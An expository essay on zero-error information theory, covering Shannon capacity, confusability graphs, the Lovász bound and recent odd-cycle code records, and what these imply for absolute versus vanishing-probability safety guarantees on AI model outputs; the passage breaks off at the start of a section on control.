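# Zero-error information theory and absolute safety guarantees on AI outputs

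## The difference between never and almost never

Zero-error information theory deals with communication in which no mistake is acceptable. The American mathematician Claude Shannon founded information theory with *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), which worked out how fast a noisy link can carry messages if its users accept some mistakes but can make them as rare as they like. He opened the zero-error branch with *The Zero Error Capacity of a Noisy Channel* (1956), which examined how fast the link can carry messages without any mistakes. Ruling out mistakes entirely leaves the maximum speed unchanged on some links, lowers it on others, and reduces it to zero on some very ordinary ones.

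AI safety has a similar pair of demands. A developer may promise that a chatbot will almost never give instructions for making a nerve agent, while a regulator may want it never to do so. Does an AI system lose all or most of its usefulness if it must never emit certain outputs, rather than emit them with a probability that its makers can make as low as they like?

### One channel, two capacities

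A *channel*, in Shannon's sense, is a rule that gives the probability of each received symbol for each symbol sent. One example is a line that carries 0s and 1s and flips each digit independently with probability 1/100. Sender and receiver can guard against errors by agreeing on a *block code*, a list of M strings, each n symbols long, in which each string stands for one message. The *rate* of the code is log2(M)/n, in bits per use of the channel. Sending every digit three times and decoding by majority vote is a block code with M = 2, n = 3 and a rate of one third.

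Shannon calculated that the bare line, sending 1,000 digits per second, carries 919 bits of information per second. Each digit carries one bit minus the receiver's remaining uncertainty about what was sent, which is 0.081 bits here. Subtracting only the ten wrong digits would give 990 bits per second, which is too high because the receiver doesn't know which ten are wrong. The same method would give 500 bits per second for a line of pure noise, since half its digits would be right by chance.

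The quantity left after this subtraction is the *mutual information* I(X;Y) between the symbol sent, X, and the symbol received, Y. It measures how much seeing Y reduces uncertainty about X, on average. The *ordinary capacity* of a channel is the largest mutual information the sender can achieve by choosing how often to use each symbol: C = max I(X;Y). For the line with one flip in a hundred, C is 0.919 bits per use. Some recent work, such as *Hedetniemi's conjecture for Shannon OR-capacity* (2026), uses the descriptive name "vanishing-error capacity" for C.

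Shannon's 1948 theorem says that codes can make errors as rare as one likes at any rate below C, but not at rates above it. Shannon noted that one would expect a worse result, like that of repetition, which makes errors rarer but only as its rate falls to a third, a fifth, an eleventh, and so on towards zero. Long blocks avoid this loss of rate, as a rough count shows. Over n uses, the sender has about 2^(nH(X)) typical strings to choose from, where H(X) is the uncertainty about a symbol before transmission. Each received string has about 2^(nH(X|Y)) plausible causes, where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the sender assigns 2^(nR) messages to typical strings at random, the expected number of wrong messages among the plausible causes is about 2^(n(R−C)). When the rate R is below C, this number shrinks towards zero as the blocks get longer, but it does not reach zero at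 any finite length.

*Zero-error capacity*, written C0, is the highest rate at which the chance of error is exactly zero (strictly, the least upper bound of such rates). For the line that flips digits, C0 is 0, although the line can carry up to 0.919 bits per use if the chance of error only has to approach zero. If the sender repeats each digit eleven times and the receiver takes a majority vote, the vote is wrong less than once in two billion tries, but the noise can still flip all eleven digits, with probability 10^-22. Every code for this line has some chance of error, because any string sent can arrive as any other string of the same length. Shannon showed that if every two input symbols can produce some common received symbol, a code with M words of length n has an error probability of at least ((M−1)/M) × p^n, where p is the smallest transition probability above zero. This bound falls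 exponentially as n grows, but it stays above zero.

### Four claims behind one word

The *support* of a probability distribution is the set of outcomes with probability above zero. A channel's zero-error capacity, C0, depends only on its supports, because they determine which input symbols a receiver could ever confuse. How often the confusion happens is irrelevant. *Neuromorphic Twins for Networked Control and Decision-Making* (2022) states that all channels whose probability tables have zeros in the same places have the same C0. Improving the line from one flip in a hundred to one in a trillion raises C almost to 1 but leaves C0 unchanged.

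In *Zero-Error Communication over Networks*, Wullschleger (2004) describes a channel without probabilities, by listing the possible outputs for each input. One reason he gives is relevant to safety: this description still applies when the probabilities are unknown or do not exist, for instance when a malicious party always picks the worst available outcome. Someone attacking a chatbot is usually in a weaker position, because they control the prompt but not the model's random draws. However, they can try many prompts, each of them many times.

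With support in hand, it is possible to pull apart four claims that people often run together.

- **The output is impossible.** It is not among the things that the system can do. A thermostat whose only outputs are "on" and "off" cannot emit a recipe for poison.
- **The output has probability exactly zero.** This is a statement about a distribution, and it can be weaker. In an idealised model of darts, the chance of hitting any point named beforehand is zero, and yet the dart lands on some point. For finite strings of text and a fixed prompt the oddity goes away, because a string of probability zero is simply one outside the support. It comes back through the choice of prompts. If testers draw their prompts from a distribution that gives some prompt no weight, the measured chance of failure can be zero while the failure waits for whoever types that prompt.
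- **The probability tends to zero.** This describes a sequence of systems, such as Shannon's ever longer codes, and no member of the sequence need be free of error.
- **The probability is below a fixed bound.** This describes one system and one number. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) belongs here, with rigorous bounds on the probability of harmful output.

An *absolute guarantee* must mean that a forbidden output has probability exactly zero in every situation covered, not just on average across situations. A *vanishing-error guarantee* means that the probability is below a bound the designer can make as small as they like. If the bound applies to each reply, the overall risk depends on how many replies the system gives. For example, if each reply independently has a one-in-a-billion chance of failure, a system that gives a billion replies has about a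 63% chance of failing at least once.

A text generator's error rate can fall to zero in the long run even if it never stops making errors. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that an idealised generator can do some tasks with an error rate that falls to zero, but not with only finitely many errors.

### What a language model can emit

A language model writes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The exponential of a finite number is never zero, so no word gets a probability of zero, as *On Architectures for Including Visual Information in Neural Language Models* (2019) points out. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025)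 observes that a softmax model therefore gives nonzero probability to every string of tokens, including ways of splitting a text into tokens that the model's own tokenizer would never produce.

For the bare model, "it will never write this" is false, because the passage is still in the model's support, the set of outputs with nonzero probability. A forbidden passage of 200 tokens, each with a one in a million chance given those before it, has probability 10^-1200. Nobody will ever see it come up by accident, but it is still possible. Training against such passages lowers their probabilities, but not to zero, and a different prompt may raise them again. Running systems do contain some exact zeros, because many of them discard the least likely tokens before each random draw. But they select these tokens by likelihood rather than harm, so the discarded tokens change with every prompt. To get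 a dependable zero, designers have to cut the support on purpose, for example by masking forbidden tokens or by putting a filter between the model and the user.

### The price, and the unit to count it in

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) models a generator that produces an output from a prompt and a random seed. Its possible outputs are all those that some prompt and seed can produce. A guard inspects each output and blocks or passes it. The guard is *sound* if it blocks every forbidden output, *permissive* if it passes every permitted one, and *exact* if it does both. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a guard that blocks everything lets no forbidden output through.

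The important quantity is therefore *usable capacity*, or how much a system can still do under a guarantee. Its natural measure depends on the system. For a code, it is the rate. For a filter, it is the share of harmless outputs that get through. For a system that can decline to answer, it is *coverage*, the share of cases in which the system answers. Declining, called *abstention*, makes the system less useful but does not count as an error. For a text generator that must stay inside a permitted set, the measure is breadth, or how much of that set the generator can produce.

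A guard that gives an absolute guarantee can block infinitely many permitted outputs and still block very little permitted traffic, as an example from Amer and colleagues shows. Suppose that a model can emit every finite string, and that no algorithm can decide for every string whether it breaks the policy. Then every sound guard blocks infinitely many permitted outputs. But for any probability distribution on the outputs and any tolerance δ > 0, some sound guard blocks a permitted output with probability less than δ. Such a guard passes the permitted strings in a finite set that carries more than 1−δ of the probability, and blocks everything else. The small loss holds only for the distribution chosen in advance, and no single algorithm can produce such guards from every finite set of strings. Still, anyone who says that an absolute guarantee makes a system useless should say whether they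 are counting strings or traffic.

### No theorem joins zero-error capacity to AI outputs

Nobody appears to have published a theorem that applies zero-error capacity to the outputs of an AI system. There is plenty of work nearby.

The analysis by Amer and colleagues is the closest in subject, but their obstacle is computation. Although their guard sees the whole output, no algorithm can sort every output correctly. If outputs have a maximum length, the forbidden ones form a finite set, so an exact guard exists in principle. In Shannon's problem, the obstacle is missing information. Even with unlimited computing power, the receiver of a flipped digit would not know what the sender sent, and limiting the message's length would not help.

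Zhou (2021), in *AI Uncertainty Based on Rademacher Complexity and Shannon Entropy*, treats an AI classifier as a channel, with medical scans as the example. He hopes for error rates that approach or equal zero, but he relies on Shannon's 1948 theorem, which shows only that they can approach it. His simplest code presents the same pattern several times. This works on a noisy line because each repetition is subject to new noise, but a fixed network will normally repeat its mistake when given the same scan again.

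Other papers also use ordinary information theory. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) models next-token prediction as communication over a noisy channel. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, prove that, in an idealised setting, a model with limited memory for random facts does best by being confident about some falsehoods. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) limits what a manipulated AI agent can leak by forcing its output into a fixed set of forms, so the information in each message is at most the logarithm of the number of forms. The aim is to keep capacity small because it is a danger, whereas Shannon wanted to preserve it.

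Some of the resemblances are only in name. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) proposes a "zero-error horizon", the largest problem size up to which a model makes no mistake. For multiplication by GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model since superseded, the horizon was 126, because the model got 127 × 82 wrong. This horizon is a test score and doesn't involve a channel or code. *On the Zero-Error Capacity of Semantic Channels with Input and Output Memories* (2024) uses the real C0, but for messages between a sender and a receiver. Research is more active in the opposite direction, applying AI to zero-error theory. *Strengthening Recursive Constructions for Zero-Error Shannon Capacity* (2026) describes how researchers now use language models to find better zero-error codes.

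The closest counterpart in machine learning is probably the *conflict graph* of *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021). Its points are examples from different classes, and a line joins two of them if an attacker could alter both until they are identical. No classifier can then be right about both, so such pairs are very much like Shannon's confusable symbols. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) extends the method to many classes. Both papers calculate the smallest error that any classifier must make on a given set of examples, not a rate at which error-free communication is possible.

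The link between C0 and AI safety is a correspondence in which the symbol sent is the actual case, harmful or harmless, and the symbol received is whatever a checker can observe of it. If a harmful case and a harmless one can look exactly alike to the checker, a checker that must never let harm through has to block both. This follows from the definition of support, without any theorem about capacity. The numbers C and C0 do not carry over as easily, because they are limits on what two cooperating parties can achieve when the sender picks strings for the receiver to tell apart. The author of a harmful text has no reason to help the checker in this way and may be trying to make the text look harmless.

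## Confusability graphs and codes that cannot fail

C0 depends only on which symbols a receiver could mix up, so Shannon could drop the probabilities and work with a diagram. The *confusability graph* of a channel has one point for each symbol the sender can use, and a line between two symbols if they could both produce the same received symbol. For the channel that sometimes flips digits, the graph is two points joined by a line.

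Another channel has five symbols, 0 to 4, arranged in a ring. Each symbol arrives either unchanged or as the next one round the ring, so 0 arrives as 0 or 1, and 4 arrives as 4 or 0. A line joins 0 and 1 because both can arrive as 1, but no line joins 0 and 2 because they can't arrive as the same symbol. The graph is a pentagon, which mathematicians write as C5 (a cycle of five points, unrelated to the capacities C and C0).

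An *independent set* is a set of points in a graph with no line between any two of them. For a single use of a channel, a zero-error code is the same thing as an independent set. If a code contains two joined symbols, some received symbol can come from either, and however the receiver decodes it, the result will be wrong for one of the two with probability above zero. If no two symbols in the code are joined, each received symbol can come from at most one of them, and the receiver can look up which. The size of the largest independent set in a graph G is its *independence number*, α(G). For the pentagon it is 2, since any three of the five symbols include two neighbours.

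### Many uses of the channel

Over d uses, the sender transmits a word of d symbols. Two words are confusable only if, in every position, their symbols are equal or joined by a line, because a single position with distinguishable symbols lets the receiver tell the words apart with certainty. The graph that joins confusable words is the *strong product* of d copies of G, or the d-th strong power of G, written G^d here. Its independence number α(G^d) is the size of the largest zero-error code with words of length d.

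To compare codes of different lengths, one takes the d-th root. A code of 8 words of length 3 does as much as 2 safe symbols per use, because 8^(1/3) = 2. The *Shannon capacity* of the graph is the least upper bound of these figures over all lengths:

Θ(G) = sup α(G^d)^(1/d).

Shannon showed in 1956 that C0 is the base-2 logarithm of Θ. A sender can join a word from a code of length d to a word from a code of length e, so α(G^(d+e)) is at least α(G^d) × α(G^e). Any single code therefore gives a lower bound on Θ. For the line that flips digits, C0 is 0, so Θ is 1.

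### Five safe pairs in the pentagon

With one use of the pentagon channel, the sender has two safe symbols, say 0 and 2. Using them twice gives 2 × 2 = 4 safe words. Shannon found five: 00, 12, 24, 31 and 43. Each word can arrive in four ways, and no received pair appears twice:

| Word sent | Pairs that can arrive |
|---|---|
| 00 | 00, 01, 10, 11 |
| 12 | 12, 13, 22, 23 |
| 24 | 24, 20, 34, 30 |
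| 31 | 31, 32, 41, 42 |
| 43 | 43, 44, 03, 04 |

In each listed word, the second symbol is twice the first, counting round the ring. If the first symbols of two words are two places apart, the receiver can tell the words apart by the first position. If the first symbols are neighbours, the second symbols are two places apart, so the receiver can use the second position. Neither position is enough by itself, since all five symbols occur in each. Five words in two uses give Θ(C5) ≥ √5, about 2.236 symbols or 1.16 bits per use, compared with 1 bit from repeating the one-use code.

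No two-use code can have six words. Codewords that start with 0 or 1 can be confused in the first position, so their second symbols must form an independent set, and there are at most two such words. The same is true of words that start with 1 or 2, with 2 or 3, with 3 or 4, and with 4 or 0. The sizes of these five groups add up to at most ten, and this total counts every word twice, so the code has at most five words.

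The same count works at any length. Each extra use multiplies the size of the largest possible code by at most 5/2, so Θ(C5) ≤ 5/2. This is a case of the *fractional bound*, which goes back to Shannon's 1956 paper. Each symbol gets a weight of zero or more, and the weights in any group of mutually confusable symbols must add up to at most 1. The largest possible total weight is an upper bound on Θ. On the pentagon, this maximum is 5/2, reached by giving each symbol a weight of 1/2.

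### Lovász's umbrella

That left Θ(C5) somewhere between 2.236 and 2.5, where it stayed for more than twenty years. In 1979 the mathematician László Lovász used geometry to prove that Shannon's code is the best possible at any length.

We assign each symbol an arrow u of length 1, in a space with as many dimensions as needed, so that any two symbols the receiver can't confuse have perpendicular arrows. We also choose another arrow c of length 1, called the handle. The arrows of an independent set are all perpendicular to each other, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squares (c·u)² over that set add up to at most 1, the squared length of the handle. If every symbol's square is at least 1/t, an independent set can have at most t members. The *Lovász number* of the graph, ϑ(G), is the smallest t that some choice of arrows and handle achieves.

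So far, the bound covers only codes that use the channel once. To extend it to longer words, Lovász gave each word the tensor product of its symbols' arrows, which is an arrow in a larger space. The inner product of two such arrows is the product of the inner products at each position. If two words have symbols that cannot be confused in some position, one factor is zero, so the words' arrows are perpendicular. For words of length d, the handle becomes the tensor product of d copies of c, and its squared inner product with any word's arrow is at least 1/t^d. A zero-error code of length d therefore has at most t^d words. This holds for every d, so Θ(G) ≤ ϑ(G).

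For the pentagon, the arrows are the five ribs of an umbrella, evenly spaced round the handle. As the umbrella opens, the angle between ribs two places apart grows from zero, reaching exactly 90 degrees when the ribs are about 48 degrees from the handle. Then (c·u)² is 1/√5 for every rib, so ϑ(C5) is at most √5. Shannon's five words show that Θ(C5) is at least √5, so Θ(C5) is exactly √5.

Longer odd rings need more than three dimensions, but there is a formula for them all. Polak and Schrijver (2018) give it for a ring of n symbols, with n odd:

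Θ(Cn) ≤ ϑ(Cn) = n·cos(π/n) / (1 + cos(π/n)).

The Lovász number never exceeds the fractional bound. Mghirbi and Douglas (2026) note in *The Lovász number is not alone* that the two agree on perfect graphs, among others. A graph is *perfect* if, for every subset of its points, the size of the largest independent set equals the smallest number of groups of mutually confusable points needed to cover the subset. On such a graph both bounds equal α(G), so the one-use code is already optimal and longer words do not improve on it. For example, a ring of six symbols has three safe symbols, 0, 2 and 4, and three pairs of neighbours cover it, so Θ is 3. The pentagon is the smallest graph that is not perfect, because its largest independent set has two symbols but covering all five takes three groups.

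### Seven symbols, still unsolved

Nobody knows Θ for a ring of seven symbols. The fractional bound is 3.5, and Lovász's bound of 3.31767 is still the best after more than four decades. One use gives three safe symbols. Two uses give ten safe words, compared with nine from repeating the one-use code, and three uses give 33. The counting argument above limits the three-use code to 35 words, and in 1971 Leonard Baumert, Robert McEliece and colleagues ruled out 35 and 34 by exhaustive computer search.

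The same team found a code of 343 words of length five. Its first three symbols x, y and z are free, the fourth is 2x + 2y + 2z and the fifth is 2x + 4y + 6z, with all sums taken modulo 7. If two different words were confusable, their first three symbols would differ by a, b and c, each of which is −1, 0 or 1. The fourth symbols would differ by 2(a + b + c), which is −1, 0 or 1 modulo 7 only if a + b + c is 0, 3 or −3. If the sum is 3 or −3, the fifth symbols are two places apart. If it is 0, the three differences are 1, −1 and 0 in some order, and the fifth symbols are two or three places apart. In both cases the fifth symbols are too far apart to be confused, so the receiver can tell the words apart.

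Vesel and Žerovnik in 2002 and Mathew and Östergård in 2017 later found improvements by computer search. Polak and Schrijver then combined a search with a construction from a related family of graphs and found a code with 367 words of length five.

That record stood until July 2026, when Itty, Rosin and colleagues (2026), in *Improved lower bounds for the Shannon capacity of odd cycles*, published a code of length ten with 134,753 words. This is 64 more than the 367² = 134,689 words made by pairing the 367-word code with itself. They removed eight words from the 367-word code and kept all 359² combinations of the rest. Each of the eight has a stand-in, a word that the receiver could confuse with it but with no other word of the code. The new code adds two families of 8 × 367 words, in which one half is one of the eight words or its stand-in, depending on the other half. This choice ensures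 that the receiver can't confuse a word in one family with a word in the other, and the total is 359² + 2 × 8 × 367. Buys, Polak and Zuiddam (2026) show in *Lean-verified lower bounds for the Shannon capacity of odd cycles* that a small version of the same method turns the pentagon's two safe symbols into a five-word code.

ChatGPT-5.6 Sol Pro, an OpenAI model, found the ten-symbol code by writing and running its own search programs. Its first success had 134,690 words, one more than the previous record, and the researchers kept asking it for larger codes. They had already tried for more than three months to beat the record, including with search programs written by another AI system, without success.

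Yu Gao then showed that this construction can be applied again to its own result, so that codes of length 5 can be used to build codes of length 10, 15, 25 and eventually 200. Buys and colleagues improved the starting code with help from ChatGPT and Claude, and formalised their bounds in Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. The check covers both the starting codes and the rule for combining them. A later version of their method combines three or more codes at a time. In August, Ravi Tandon of the University of Arizona raised the bound again in *Strengthening Recursive Constructions for Zero-Error Shannon Capacity* by letting different parts of the construction use different helper codes. His bound uses explicit certificates and exact integer arithmetic, and appears to be the current record.

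| Year | Found by | Words | Length | Θ(C7) is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Baumert and colleagues | 343 | 5 | 3.214095 |
| 2002 | Vesel and Žerovnik | 108 | 4 | 3.223709 |
| 2017 | Mathew and Östergård | 350 | 5 | 3.227108 |
| 2018 | Polak and Schrijver | 367 | 5 | 3.257865 |
| 2026 | Itty and colleagues | 134,753 | 10 | 3.258020 |
| 2026 | Gao | about 10^102 | 200 | 3.258789 |
| 2026 | Buys and colleagues | about 10^102 | 200 | 3.258805 |
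| 2026 | Buys and colleagues, updated | about 10^256 | 500 | 3.258827 |
| 2026 | Tandon | about 10^256 | 500 | 3.258832 |

All the work of 2026 closed less than 2% of the gap between the 367-word code and Lovász's bound. The true value may equal Lovász's bound. According to *Shannon capacity of the 7-cycle*, an entry in an online collection of mathematical constants, Θ could equal ϑ for every odd ring, but nobody has proved this for any ring larger than the pentagon.

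### Why Θ is so hard to find

Even at a fixed length, finding the largest code can be infeasible. The seven-symbol ring has only 7^4 = 2,401 words of length four, yet Itty and colleagues report that the maximum size of a zero-error code among them is unknown, though 108 words are possible. Finding the independence number of a general graph, even approximately, is NP-hard, and the number of words grows exponentially with length. A good code at one length also gives little information about the next length. On the seven-symbol ring, the best known code of length four carries more information per channel use than the optimal code of length three, and the best known code of length five carries more still.

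Combining two channels can also give a larger Θ than the sum of their separate values. Suppose a sender chooses between two channels, with graphs G and H, at each use, and the receiver always sees which one was chosen. The combined graph is G and H side by side with no lines between them. Shannon proved that its capacity is at least Θ(G) + Θ(H), and conjectured that it is never more. Noga Alon disproved the conjecture in 1998. *The Shannon capacity of graph powers* (2025) recounts that he found pairs of graphs whose combined capacity is much larger than the sum.

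The extra capacity comes from words that use both channels. Let G be a graph with n points, and let H be its complement, which has lines exactly where G has none. If the sender transmits each symbol v once through each channel, all n resulting words are safe, because two different symbols are joined in only one of the graphs and the receiver can tell them apart by the other channel. (Shannon's pentagon code works this way, because the complement of a pentagon is another pentagon and doubling each symbol turns one into the other.) The sender can also use the channels in any order that gives each half the uses, and the order carries information. For long words, this approaches 2√n safe symbols per use. For the pentagon, 2√5 equals the sum of the two capacities, but for Alon's graphs the sum is far below 2√n.

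Combining groups of symbols can increase a channel's capacity even when it looks useless. *Hedetniemi's conjecture for Shannon OR-capacity* constructs a channel with 80 symbols in two groups, where every symbol of one group is confusable with every symbol of the other. Neither group has a capacity above 20/3 by itself, but together they have a capacity above 7. An engineer who judges a system only by what each part can do without error may therefore underestimate the whole.

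### What an algorithm can and cannot compute

Boche and Deppe (2020), in *Computability of the Zero-Error Capacity of Noisy Channels*, proved that no algorithm can compute C0 from a channel's table of probabilities if it receives each probability as a series of increasingly accurate approximations. Their example is the line that flips digits, where C0 is 1 bit per use if the chance δ of a flip is exactly zero, and 0 if δ is anything between zero and one half. An algorithm for C0 would therefore have to recognise when a number is exactly zero, and approximations can't settle that. For any computer program, we can define δ as 2^−k if the program halts after k steps, and 0 if it runs forever. We can then compute δ to any accuracy by running the program for long enough. But an algorithm that could tell whether δ is exactly zero could also tell whether the program ever halts, and Alan Turing proved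 in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs.

Boche and Deppe show an asymmetry that matters for safety. An algorithm can always confirm that C0 is zero when it is, by refining its approximations until every pair of symbols turns out to be confusable, but no algorithm can always confirm that C0 is above zero when it is. Measurement has the same difficulty, because no amount of testing can establish that an error probability is exactly zero. A million error-free transmissions are consistent with a line that never flips a digit, but also with one that flips a digit once in a billion uses.

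This theorem applies to channels whose probabilities are given as approximations. It does not show that Θ is uncomputable when the graph itself is given. If the probabilities are exact fractions, a computer can determine the confusability graph from them and then only has to compute Θ. As Boche and Deppe stress in their conclusion, it is not known whether any algorithm can do that for every graph. *On the undecidability of quantum channel capacities* (2026) still describes the problem as notoriously difficult.

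Once the graph is known, the asymmetry is reversed. If Θ is above a given threshold, a computer will eventually confirm this by trying every code of every length, because a single good enough code proves it. Alon asked whether a computer can also confirm every case in which Θ is below a threshold. The question is still open. A positive answer would make Θ computable, because a program could then approximate its value from both sides.

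Mghirbi and Douglas describe Jeroen Zuiddam's theorem that Θ is always the smallest value in an infinite family of upper bounds that includes the Lovász number and the fractional bound. The theorem gives no method for finding the bound that equals Θ for a particular graph. Zuiddam's proof uses Zorn's lemma, which guarantees that certain objects exist without constructing them.

### The price of "never" on seven symbols

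A designer can use a zero-error code and check its guarantee completely without knowing Θ. The 367-word code works on any channel whose confusability graph is the seven-symbol ring, and the receiver only needs to look up which word could have produced the sequence it received.

A zero-error guarantee can lower the achievable rate even if the designer knows the noise exactly. Suppose that each of the seven symbols arrives unchanged half the time and as its neighbour the other half. The channel's ordinary capacity is then log2(7/2), or 1.807 bits per use. Its zero-error capacity lies between 1.704 bits, from Tandon's code, and 1.730 bits, from Lovász's bound. Ruling out errors entirely therefore lowers the maximum rate by between 0.077 and 0.103 bits per use, and nobody has determined the exact figure.

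## How far zero-error capacity falls below ordinary capacity

On the seven-symbol ring, zero-error capacity is less than 6% below ordinary capacity. The two are equal on some other channels, but some very good channels have a zero-error capacity of zero.

### From no loss to total loss

Information theorists call the ring channels *typewriter channels*, because each symbol is like a key that sometimes prints the next letter. If each of the q symbols changes to the next one with probability ε and otherwise arrives unchanged, *Bounds on the reliability of typewriter channels* (2017) gives the ordinary capacity C as log2(q) − H(ε). Here H(ε) = −ε log2 ε − (1−ε) log2(1−ε) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether a symbol changed. If symbols change half the time, H(ε) is 1 bit and C is log2(q/2).

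With four symbols that slip half the time, the ordinary capacity C is exactly 1 bit per use. The sender can get the same rate without any errors by using only 0 and 2, which the receiver can never confuse. With five symbols, C is log2(5/2), or 1.322 bits, while the zero-error capacity C0 is log2 √5, or 1.161 bits, by Shannon's pentagon code and Lovász's bound. An absolute guarantee therefore lowers the maximum rate by 12%, or about 161 bits in every thousand uses.

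These comparisons depend on how often the symbols slip. If symbols in the four-symbol channel slip only one time in a hundred, C rises to 1.919 bits, but C0 stays at 1 bit because the same pairs are still confusable. The gap can therefore be larger on a less noisy channel, because only users who accept rare errors benefit from the lower noise.

Zero-error capacity C0 can be zero even when ordinary capacity C is positive. As Zhang, Jaggi and Budkuley (2020) state in *Tight List-Sizes for Oblivious AVCs under Constraints*, C0 is positive if and only if the confusability graph is not complete, meaning that at least one pair of symbols cannot be confused. The simplest case where C0 is zero is the channel that flips each bit with some probability p strictly between 0 and 1, for which C is 1 − H(p).

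The *binary erasure channel* replaces each digit with a blank with probability δ and otherwise delivers it correctly. The receiver always knows which digits are missing, and C is 1 − δ. But C0 is 0 for any δ above zero, because any message may arrive as a row of blanks, and a receiver who has to name a message must then guess. A receiver who may decline to answer does much better. Sahai and Mitter, in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, give a more extreme example, a channel that either delivers a real number in full or loses it. One real number can hold any amount of information in its digits, so C is infinite, but C0 is still 0.

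| Channel | C, bits per use | C0, bits per use | Share of C lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four symbols, slip half the time | 1 | 1 | none |
| Five symbols, slip half the time | 1.322 | 1.161 | 12% |
| Four symbols, slip 1 time in 100 | 1.919 | 1 | 48% |
| Five symbols, slip 1 time in 100 | 2.241 | 1.161 | 48% |
| Two symbols, flip 1 time in 100 | 0.919 | 0 | all |
| Two symbols, 1 in 10 erased | 0.9 | 0 | all |

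The losses in the last two rows are total because the line could flip or erase every digit in a block. Suppose the hardware guaranteed at most 50 flips in any block of 1,000 digits. The sender could then choose codewords one at a time, after each choice striking out every string that differs from the chosen word in 100 places or fewer. Each choice strikes out fewer than 2^465 of the 2^1000 strings, so the code gets at least 2^535 words. Any two codewords differ in more than 100 places, so after up to 50 flips the received string is still closer to the codeword sent than to any other. The rate is at least 0.535 with no errors, even against an opponent who sees the codeword and chooses which digits to flip. This is the Gilbert–Varshamov bound, which Zhang and colleagues list as the best lower bound known for that problem.

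The same code also works well on the ordinary line with one flip in a hundred. The probability of more than 50 flips in a block is then below 10^-17, but this assumption about the noise doesn't rule them out, so the guarantee is no longer absolute.

### What a probability of 10^-30 can do

Because C0 depends only on which probabilities are zero, it can drop sharply when one of them rises from 0 to 10^-30. A perfect binary line has C = C0 = 1. If each digit flips with probability 10^-30, C falls by about 10^-28 bits and C0 falls to 0. At a billion digits per second, the first flip would come after about 30 trillion years on average.

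C0 can also jump down without reaching zero. Suppose that in the five-symbol ring, symbol 0 now has a 10^-30 chance of arriving as 2. Symbols 0 and 2 become confusable, so 0, 1 and 2 form one group of mutually confusable symbols, and 3 and 4 form another. These two groups cover the whole graph, so no code can do better than two safe symbols per use, and C0 drops from 1.161 bits to exactly 1. Shannon's five-word code fails because it contains 00 and 12, both of which can now arrive as 12.

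In the four-symbol ring, however, the same leak from 0 to 2 leaves C0 at 1 bit, because the sender can switch to 1 and 3, which the receiver can still tell apart. A tiny probability lowers C0 only if it makes two symbols confusable and all the best codes rely on telling those two apart.

Testing can never rule out such a leak, so an engineer who relies on C0 needs another reason, such as the circuit's design, to believe that the transition is impossible. A mistake about the leak changes C only in the 28th decimal place.

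### How fast errors become rare

On the line that flips each digit with probability 0.01, the zero-error capacity is 0, but a code with a substantial rate can have an extremely small chance of error. For example, a code with blocks of n = 1,000 digits and a rate of R = 0.5, well below C = 0.919, has 2^500 codewords. We choose each digit of every codeword by tossing a coin.

If a wrong codeword differs from the transmitted one in d places, the noise makes it look at least as plausible as the right one with probability at most z^d, where z = 2√(p(1−p)) = 0.199. Two random codewords agree in a given place half the time, which contributes a factor of 1, and differ half the time, which contributes a factor of z. On average, then, a given wrong codeword wins with probability at most

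((1 + z)/2)^n = 2^(−nR0), where R0 = 1 − log2(1 + z) = 0.738.

This R0 is the *cutoff rate*, a different quantity from C0. The code has fewer than 2^(nR) wrong codewords, so the chance that the decoder picks one of them is below 2^(−n(R0−R)) = 2^-238, which is less than 10^-71. That chance is an average over all random codes, so at least one code must do at least as well.

The figure of one chance in 10^71 is more accurate for the model than for any real line. The calculation assumes that flips are independent, and a severed cable or a faulty decoder is far more likely.

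Doubling the block length squares the bound, to about 10^-143, without lowering the rate. Dalai (2012), in *Lower Bounds on the Probability of Error for Classical and Classical-Quantum Channels*, explains that the error probability of the best codes falls exponentially with block length at every rate below C. This probability is roughly 2^(−nE(R)), where n is the block length and E(R) is the channel's *error exponent* at rate R. The bound for random codes implies that E(0.5) is at least 0.238 for this line.

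E(0.5) cannot be much higher, because a line that rarely flips digits can by chance flip many in one block. If a line flipped 11% of its digits on average, its capacity would be 0.5, and codes above that rate would be unreliable. A line that flips 1% on average will flip 11% of a long block of n digits with probability about 2^(−0.244n). This is the idea behind the *sphere-packing bound*, which puts E(0.5) at no more than 0.244.

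On channels that allow zero-error codes, the error exponent E(R) is infinite at rates below C0. For the five-symbol ring with even odds of a slip, *Bounds on the Reliability of a Typewriter Channel* (2016) places the interesting range of rates between 1.161 and 1.322 bits, where errors can be made as rare as one likes but not eliminated. Below this range errors can be avoided entirely, and above it they cannot be made rare. The four-symbol ring with even odds has no such range, because its exponent drops from infinity to zero at 1 bit.

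A general formula for E(R) would therefore also give C0 for every channel, including the seven-symbol ring. *Computability of the Channel Reliability Function and Related Bounds* (2021) describes the exponent as known above a critical rate but generally not below it. On the line with one flip in a hundred, the critical rate is 0.559, so the exponent at rate 0.5 is known only to within the two bounds above. According to Dalai, research on exponents and research on C0 proceeded separately after Lovász's proof. Dalai then derived Lovász's bound from a quantum version of the sphere-packing bound. *Bounds on the reliability of typewriter channels* observes that careful study of an older bound on exponents could have determined the pentagon's C0 at least ten years before Lovász did.

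All these codes reduce errors by using longer blocks, so the receiver has to wait longer for each message. A delay of a thousand digits is acceptable for a file transfer, but too long for correcting a machine that is falling over.

### Steering an unstable machine

Control engineers call the machine they want to steer the *plant*. In the simplest case, its state is one number x(t), such as the tilt of a balancing robot, which changes according to

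x(t+1) = λx(t) + u(t) + w(t).

Because λ is greater than 1, any tilt grows by this factor at each step unless the correction u(t) counteracts it. The disturbance w(t), such as a gust of wind, has a known maximum size. A sensor measures x and sends the measurement over a link to a controller elsewhere, which chooses u.

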